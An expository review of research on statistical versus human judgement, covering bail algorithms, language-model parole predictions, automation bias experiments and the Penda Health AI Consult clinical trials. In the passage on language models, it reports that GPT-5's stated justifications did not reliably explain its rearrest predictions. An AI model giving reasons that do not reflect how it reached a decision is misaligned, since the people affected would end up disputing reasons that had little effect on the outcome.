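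Dressel also argued that tools with 65% to 70% accuracy are not good enough to justify keeping someone in jail, even if they are slightly more accurate than people. A 2012 analysis that Palo Alto University cites supports this concern. Across 73 samples, only 41% of the people classed as high risk by tools for predicting violence went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not.

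### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

A bail algorithm is hard to compare with actual judges because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Leaving jailed defendants out of the comparison would exclude everyone whom the algorithm would have released but the judge jailed, and the judge may have had good reasons for jailing them that the records don't contain.

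Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Some judges released many more defendants than others, although they received broadly similar cases. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Two judges each see 100 comparable defendants:

1. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court.
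2. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court.
3. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and picks the ten it considers riskiest. Seven of these ten missed court.
4. If the court had jailed those ten as well, it would have released 80 people, of whom 11 would have missed court.

The algorithm matches the strict judge's release rate with 11 missed appearances instead of 14. The comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, because the lenient judge had released everyone the algorithm chose to jail. But it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone the lenient judge had jailed.

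Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk judges had to consider under New York law. The researchers also reported reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

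These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Courts have to assign cases at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges also have to be about as good as strict ones at spotting danger that the records don't show. In the example, the algorithm starts with a group from which the lenient judge has already removed ten people, so its results benefit from whatever that judge noticed about them.

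The headline figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm re-ranks all defendants, including those whom judges had jailed. To estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make the further assumption that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed some of them because of a threat made in the courtroom, those defendants were probably more dangerous than their records suggest, and the true gain would be smaller.

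These gains also can't be credited to the tools that courts already use. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, points out that advanced machine learning seems to be rare in actual crime risk assessment, though researchers often use it as the benchmark for judges.

### Language models enter the contest

The systems discussed so far learned from past cases with known outcomes. In *Computational Clinical Judgment* (2026), Laqueur and Copus tested whether language models could predict rearrest without such training. They gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for the risk of rearrest. They compared the results with those of a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases, using 91 administrative variables such as those in a prison file. GPT-5 predicted rearrest more accurately than the trained model, despite having no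 specific training on arrest outcomes.

This result is remarkable but fragile. At about 70% accuracy on 113 cases, the margin of error is around eight points either way, and the best of seven models will look good partly by luck. The two systems also used different data, so GPT-5 may have been more accurate because the hearing transcripts contain information that the 91 variables do not. A statistical model that could use the transcripts might have done as well. Laqueur and Copus also found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions, so a prisoner who relied on them could end up disputing reasons that had little effect on the prediction.

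Some studies measure how closely language models agree with people, which is different from accuracy. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with judges' decisions in 150 cases. A model that always agreed with the judge would repeat all the judge's mistakes and be useless as a check. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) treat agreement and accuracy separately when they test three language models on predicting reoffending. They warn that the human predictions they use are noisy and sometimes biased.

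In medicine, many comparisons use written vignettes, for which someone has already selected the relevant facts. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) included randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. It compared diagnoses by physicians and a language model at triage, after a doctor's first assessment and on admission, and the model did better. Both gave second opinions based on the written record, so the study did not test examining the patient or deciding what to write down.

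The emergency study concerns a kind of question that Meehl left to clinicians. A diagnosis in an emergency department has too many possible answers for anyone to build a table with a rate for each one. If language models keep doing well on such questions, the argument for leaving these questions to people will need a different basis, such as the physical examination or responsibility for the patient.

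### Counting the exceptions

Meehl wanted somebody to count how often a clinician's exceptions to the formula turned out well. Records from prisons and probation services make this possible, because many of their risk tools let an assessor change the result, and the records include both the original and the changed result. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found 21 studies of such overrides, covering eight tools for adult and young offenders.

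Among offenders whose risk level an assessor had changed, the original result had an AUC of 0.674 and the changed one 0.593. The changes therefore removed nearly half of the tool's advantage over a coin toss, which would score 0.5. The review concludes that assessors use overrides frequently, and that overrides do not improve predictions and in many cases seem to make them worse.

Examining overrides is a more direct test than comparing people and formulas over a whole caseload, because it covers only the cases where someone thought the formula was wrong. If most overrides were responses to decisive facts that the formula omitted, such as a broken leg, accuracy should have risen. But as Grove and Meehl recognised, an average can hide a few excellent overrides among many poor ones.

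The test may also be unfair to some assessors. Suppose a probation officer raises a man's risk level from medium to high, and the man is then supervised more closely and does not reoffend. The change will count as an error, even if the closer supervision prevented a crime. An officer may also raise someone's risk level to get him a place on a treatment programme, rather than to predict that he will reoffend. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of such overrides in Quebec, identified combinations of offender characteristics associated with overrides, but it could not establish the professionals' reasoning and allowed that outside factors might have influenced their decisions.

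People can use discretion without making predictions less accurate. In structured professional judgement, an assessor must consider a fixed list of risk factors and then gives an overall rating without adding up points. Palo Alto University cites a 2008 survey of 113 studies in which such ratings predicted about as well as statistical tools. This may be because the assessor works from the list from the start, whereas someone who overrides a statistical result lets one striking fact displace a result that already reflected the others. That is only a guess, since the studies compared different tools and different offenders.

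### From a better prediction to a better result

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that many equally accurate models often exist and give the same person different predictions. Two models that are each right about 70 people in 100 could disagree about as many as 60 of the 100. Comparing accuracy can therefore identify a good model without settling what to predict for each person. A model is consistent once an agency has chosen it, but someone's freedom may still depend on which of the equally accurate models the agency happened to choose. The paper proposes a "lowest-risk policy" for such disagreements, which presumably uses the prediction most favourable to the person.

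The comparisons also measure only the accuracy of predictions, because a test on old records can't show how judges will behave once they have the score. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate the gain by assuming that the court follows the algorithm in every case. If judges followed it in a random half of the cases where they disagreed with it, the court would get roughly half the gain. If they followed it only where they already agreed with it, no defendant's outcome would change, however accurate the algorithm was.

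## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Experiments can show which machine advice people follow and which they reject, because the researcher knows the right answers, decides when the advice will be wrong and randomly chooses who receives it.

### Two ways of trusting a machine too much

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students doing a simulated flight task had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain readings. Some students had a computerised aid that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

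When the aid failed to flag an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid missed the event about 41% of the time, while students who had only the gauges missed about 3% of these events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Automation bias covers both errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on its wrong advice.

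The students with the aid could see the same gauges as everyone else, but they had probably stopped looking at them. This is a particular worry for a machine check, which gives no prompt in most cases. A judge who starts to treat the absence of a prompt as approval may look less carefully at the cases where the machine is no help.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well MBA students would do. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results, and so saw its errors. They were less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. People lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same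 mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Clinicians make the same kind of error when they ignore correct alerts.

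The same person can make two errors with machine advice, following it when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. Making people more suspicious of machines in general should reduce the first error but increase the second. To reduce both, people have to get better at telling good advice from bad, which is much harder to teach.

### How trained people respond

Most experiments on machine advice use members of the public, who may not know how to do the task. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep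 or change their answer.

The researchers looked for errors in the easier rounds, where participants could check the recommendation against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and performance in practice.

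Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, almost exactly the number expected if they included every easy round with AI advice, whether or not the advice disagreed with the cadet's first answer. Someone who answered correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. The paper describes a filter for disagreements, but the totals suggest that the filter did not apply to these figures.

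The difference between cadets and the public is more credible, though its cause is unclear. The cadets, who are taught about AI at West Point, knew more about it than the public did. They were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The groups were also tested at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Both groups changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so some of what looks like trust in machines may be a willingness to take advice.

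In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with estimates from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half of them and substantially wrong on many of the others. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, because some genetic tests need a sample with at least that percentage of tumour cells.

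The AI's advice made the pathologists' estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But in 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), a pathologist whose first estimate was on the correct side of the decision threshold followed wrong advice to the wrong side. In another 29, correct advice moved a wrong estimate to the correct side, so the advice led to slightly more wrong decisions than it corrected.

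Anchoring helps to explain how both can be true. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. In a statistical model of the pathologists' final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, which is correct, and the AI's is 40%. A compromise roughly halfway between them is about 30%, which is above the decision threshold, so the pathologist makes the wrong decision.

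Moving partway towards advice is often sensible, because averaging the estimates of two equally good, independent advisers usually reduces the error. People typically move only about 30% of the way, less than the halfway point that averaging implies. Anchoring becomes a problem when people give bad advice nearly as much weight as good advice. The pathologists gave inaccurate predictions somewhat less weight than accurate ones, but could not disregard them.

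A ten-second countdown increased the weight pathologists gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. They followed wrong advice across the threshold 19 times both with and without the countdown, but the countdown raised their average error in those cases from 19 percentage points to 28. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

These results need some caution because nobody repeated the task without the AI. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and some of the pathologists might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. Still, Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies in which wrong advice overturned correct judgements in 6% to 11% of cases, so the 7% in this study is not unusual.

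Neither experiment measured errors of omission. The pathologists saw an AI estimate for every image, and participants in the aircraft experiment could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Omission may be the bigger danger with a machine check, so the old flight task is still more relevant there than either experiment.

### When disagreement takes effort

Officials who disagree with a machine's output often have to do extra work, such as filling in a form or giving a reason. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a version of this with 2,784 participants. Each saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted the errors. Half the participants only had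 to mark a statement as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right figure.

Participants who had to enter the right figure marked fewer statements as wrong. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct statements, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66% in a simple comparison). Extra work therefore seems to discourage both correct and mistaken disagreement. Whether that is acceptable depends on which error is worse. In a benefits office where wrongly refusing someone is much worse than wrongly paying them, making the machine's refusals harder to overrule would be a bad idea even if total errors stayed the same.

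Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than the design of the task. About 1,200 of them had completed a survey about those attitudes a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three statements were all correct or all wrong. This had no clear effect on the next seven answers, although Dietvorst's results suggest that three early errors might put people off. One possible reason is that Dietvorst's participants saw the true results, whereas these participants had to find the errors themselves and may have missed ones that would have made them wary. They caught 82% of misprinted figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

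### People who stop saying "I don't know"

An official may decide a case that should have waited for more information. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether machine advice makes this more likely. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose these questions because the AI in the experiments got them wrong almost every time.

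In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% of people who could ask it for advice. A replication found 44% and 3%. The next three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the second of these, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question. Its results were:

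| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With payments, people who had access to the AI would have lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without it. Anyone could have avoided the loss by admitting ignorance six times. Some people must also have followed the AI when they would otherwise have been right, because those with access gave fewer correct answers in total.

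In the experiment that measured confidence, participants' average rating also rose, from 30 to 76 out of 100, when AI was available and no money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related work by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate but more confident. A confident official is presumably less likely to ask a colleague or postpone a decision, so the added confidence may be as harmful as the wrong answer.

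The payments led people to ask for advice a little less often and answer a little more accurately, so they were capable of resisting it. The researchers had predicted that payments would make people decline more often mainly when there was no AI, but payments had a similar, modest effect with and without AI.

In these experiments, people did not treat their own ignorance as a reason to be careful with an answer they could not check. Capraro compared this to outsourcing the judgement altogether in an interview with IBM Think, which noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The AI was nearly always wrong, whereas the three newer models the researchers tried answered most of the six questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. The results therefore can't show how much AI harms accuracy in ordinary use, or what happens when advice is usually right, in which case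 answering more often might be sensible.

### Whether the pair does better than either alone

Machine advice can look very good or very bad in a single experiment, depending on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It put the resulting 370 comparisons on a common scale called Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

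People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In the average experiment, someone who knew which was better could have improved the results by using only that one.

The effect depended strongly on who was better to begin with:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
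|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. People who are nearly guessing, as they were with the reviews, have little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

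This counts against a common argument for keeping a human in the loop. An agency usually adopts a statistical rule because it seems more accurate than its staff, and combining the two did worst under those conditions. The agency may still have good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as accountability. If the law requires a human decision anyway, the more relevant comparison is between people with and without the machine's help, and on average people did better with it.

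The average also hides wide variation between experiments. Expecting the combination to beat the better of the person and the machine is a demanding standard. If the two have similar true accuracy, the one that scored higher in a small experiment was probably a little lucky, which makes the combination look worse than it is. The search covered only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it includes very little work on current language models.

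Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and argue that most of them gave people no chance to learn when to trust the machine. The typical study was a single session of 30 decisions with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right.

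With such feedback, combinations scored 0.12 above the better of the two, and without it 0.17 below, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its advice. Combinations then scored 0.30 above with feedback, which was still uncertain, and 0.31 below without it, which was a clearer result. A plausible reason is that explanations help only if people can learn which kinds come with wrong answers, and otherwise may just make the advice more persuasive.

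None of these studies randomly assigned feedback, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. In 2024 Daehwan Ahn and colleagues assigned it randomly in experiments with 1,511 people. Feedback increased people's trust in the AI but only modestly affected their performance. Feedback is also hard to provide where it is most needed. In Berger's analysis, results were worst when people received explanations but no feedback. An asylum judge would be in that position if she got an explanation with every recommendation but never learned what happened to the people refused.

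There is still little evidence on language models in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that compared clinicians working with and without a language model. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. Together, these two suggested that clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the result is compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase in accuracy.

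Two studies that used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment found an improvement of about five percentage points, but the review estimates that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Models improved the quality of clinical documents, yet about 26% to 36% of the documents still had factual errors. Clinicians using a model did not always do better than the model alone.

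### Designs meant to restore thought

If people accept machine advice without thinking about it, a different design might make them think. The best-known test of this idea is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. The researchers tried three designs of this kind, known as cognitive forcing. One made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's, one made them wait for the advice, and one showed it only if they asked. All three designs also let participants see the AI's explanation.

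Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. An office trying to interrupt reflexive choices might worry more about the second group.

People who give their own answer before seeing advice should be less anchored by it, because they have something to compare it with. The Spanish experiment on assessing defendants supports this, but answering first doesn't always help. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed they were less likely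 to ask for a colleague's opinion. People may become attached to an answer once they have committed to it. Recording an answer first did not make the radiologists slower.

Answering first also doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice or force them to reconsider carefully. The cadets answered before they saw any advice, and the pathologists answered two weeks before they saw it, but wrong advice still changed some of both groups' correct answers.

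Showing advice only on request seems to have even less effect when asking is easy, because people who want an answer will ask. In Marcoccia's experiments without payments, people asked for advice on about five of the six questions. When the advice appeared automatically, 1% declined to answer, compared with 2% in the otherwise identical experiment where people had to ask for it.

Delay gives people time to form a view while they wait. The pathologists relied on the AI more under the countdown, which suggests that time matters. In 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the AI is less confident, and found that this helped people move away from wrong advice in those cases. This takes less time than slowing down every decision, but it depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. A surgeon deciding about a deteriorating kidney may not have the extra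 time.

Explanations are probably the most popular remedy and have the most disappointing record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the view that the best designs get people to verify the advice independently. An explanation may help if it points to something people can check quickly, such as a date in the file. A general account of how the model works gives them more to read but may give them no way to catch an error.

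Warnings about AI error raise a similar difficulty. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers sometimes described the adviser as "still undergoing testing" and sometimes as extensively tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers after 4.6% of recommendations from the less tested advisers and 8.5% of those from the more tested ones, while the public's rates were almost the same for both. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the descriptions gave no information about whether to follow it. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, but it would be one only outside the experiment.

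A warning attached to particular answers should work better if it appears mainly on the wrong ones. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a supposed AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and were more accurate, because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. If every answer began that way, people would presumably soon stop noticing the warning.

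An agency can instead withhold advice when the machine is likely to be wrong. In 2022 Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested this with images from wildlife conservation. An AI system passed difficult images to people, who did best when they were told that the system had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. Hiding the prediction removes a wrong answer that might anchor them, and telling them about the deferral explains why the advice is missing. Without that explanation, people could mistake the machine's uncertainty for reassurance, as the students in the flight task seem to have done.

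Withholding advice divides the work so that machines decide only what they are good at. Vaccaro and colleagues think such divisions are promising, but found only three experiments that assigned the parts to people and machines in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. The drawback is that people are left with the hardest cases and may get little help with them.

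An AI can also argue against its own advice or advice from another source. Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with a language model that explained why each claim was true or false. People relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Giving them arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than people who used an ordinary search engine. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups a language model that acted as devil's advocate. When the model argued against another AI's recommendation, it showed some promise in helping the groups rely on that recommendation more appropriately, without adding much to their workload.

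A fluent argument against advice may persuade people even when the advice is correct. An opposing argument is most useful when it includes a fact the person can check. Otherwise, they may have to choose between two confident arguments with no better basis for deciding than before.

### Low stakes, short sessions and planted errors

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Marcoccia's participants could gain or lose 10 cents per question, and the cadets received a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. Larger consequences might make people more careful, and Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which making people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias. But in real decisions, one kind of error often has worse consequences for the decision-maker than another. A judge who releases someone against a machine's advice may be criticised in the press if that person commits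 a crime, while one who follows the advice and jails a harmless person probably won't be. Accountability of that kind could make judges follow the machine more closely, and no experiment with bonuses for accuracy can rule this out.

The sessions were also short. An official may use the same system for years, long enough to grow careless, tire of it or learn its weak points. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. They propose starting and stopping the assistance at different times for different people. Researchers could then separate its immediate effect from a habituation effect, the difference between someone who has had help with every decision so far and someone getting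 it for the first time. Stopping it for some people would also show whether they had lost skill.

The researchers also chose how often the machine was wrong, which can affect who seems to do well. In the scored part of Beck's experiment, four of the seven statements were wrong. Rejecting every statement would have scored 57%, and accepting every one 43%, so sceptics had an advantage even without reading the tables. If only one statement in 20 had been wrong, accepting everything would have scored 95%, and the sceptics' habit of rejecting correct statements would have lowered their scores much more.

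Automation bias does not necessarily disappear as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine is wrong in 500 of 1,000 cases and people follow 10% of its errors. They will make 50 mistakes because of it. If the machine is wrong in only 20 cases but people have learned to follow it in 80% of them, they will make 16. That is a large improvement for the agency, but for someone whose case is among the 20, the reviewer is now much less likely to notice the error.

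## Field trials of machines that check human decisions

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box then appeared on her screen with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), she says she would have missed it on any other day.

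A story like this shows only that a machine check can work. Field trials can measure how often it works and how much attention it wastes.

### How AI Consult works

The yellow box came from AI Consult, a program that Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built into its electronic patient records. Clinical officers, who train for about three years and see patients without a doctor, type their notes under headings such as symptoms, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time an officer leaves one of these fields, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The model also receives a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of what deserves each level of warning. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

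- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger and appears as a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can always keep the original decision. In AI Consult, the officer records a diagnosis before the model comments on it, which is the same order as in one kind of cognitive forcing.

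Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe why the timing of the check mattered. Officers had to press a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Officers also needed the green tick, because without it they sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

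### The 2025 rollout

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits, the paper's headline figure. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579, apparently because two digits were swapped.) A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits.

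After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They avoided a treatment error in about one visit in 14. These figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The earlier formula for when a check helps is most favourable when errors are this common, because there are plenty to catch.

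The colours did carry information about errors. The doctors' ratings, grouped by the last colour that the model gave (or would have given, for clinicians without the tool), were as follows:

| Last colour for that part of the visit | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

But the doctors judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick had an error. A clinician who took the tick as approval would make the same mistake as the students in the flight task who stopped watching their gauges.

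OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and helped with the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says the company also advised on developing the tool. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the results, but a company with a product to sell still had a say in most of the other choices about the study.

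The ratings are also weak because the doctors saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts people to write fuller notes, and by the end the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The doctors also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this question. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

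Penda's managers probably contributed as much as the software. During the first month, clinicians often ignored red flags. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red flag unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the flags. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which is compatible with no reduction. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached people individually, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red flags compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The clinicians who responded least did not improve.

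Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red flag also fell over time, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning. They may have learned either medicine or how to write notes that the model wouldn't flag.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the design or analysis.

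The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool decided which cases counted as failures. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

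Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, but their count of patients by clinic suggests a reason. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because the patients there are sicker, the tool's total will look bad even if it helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

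| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in both rows but worse in the total because most of its patients were at the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics, and also between clinicians, so that a few busy clinicians with unlucky patients can't dominate the result as they can in the raw count.

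The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher. The tool appeared to help at 14 of the 16 clinics, though this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's figure towards the average. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not make clear that the group with the tool had slightly more failures before adjustment.

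The trial was too small to find a modest benefit. Its designers planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A check could halve failures only if clinicians' mistakes caused at least half of them and the check caught nearly all of those mistakes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

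Most patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. In the earlier rollout, doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. The two studies used different definitions, but most of the errors evidently caused no visible harm within two weeks.

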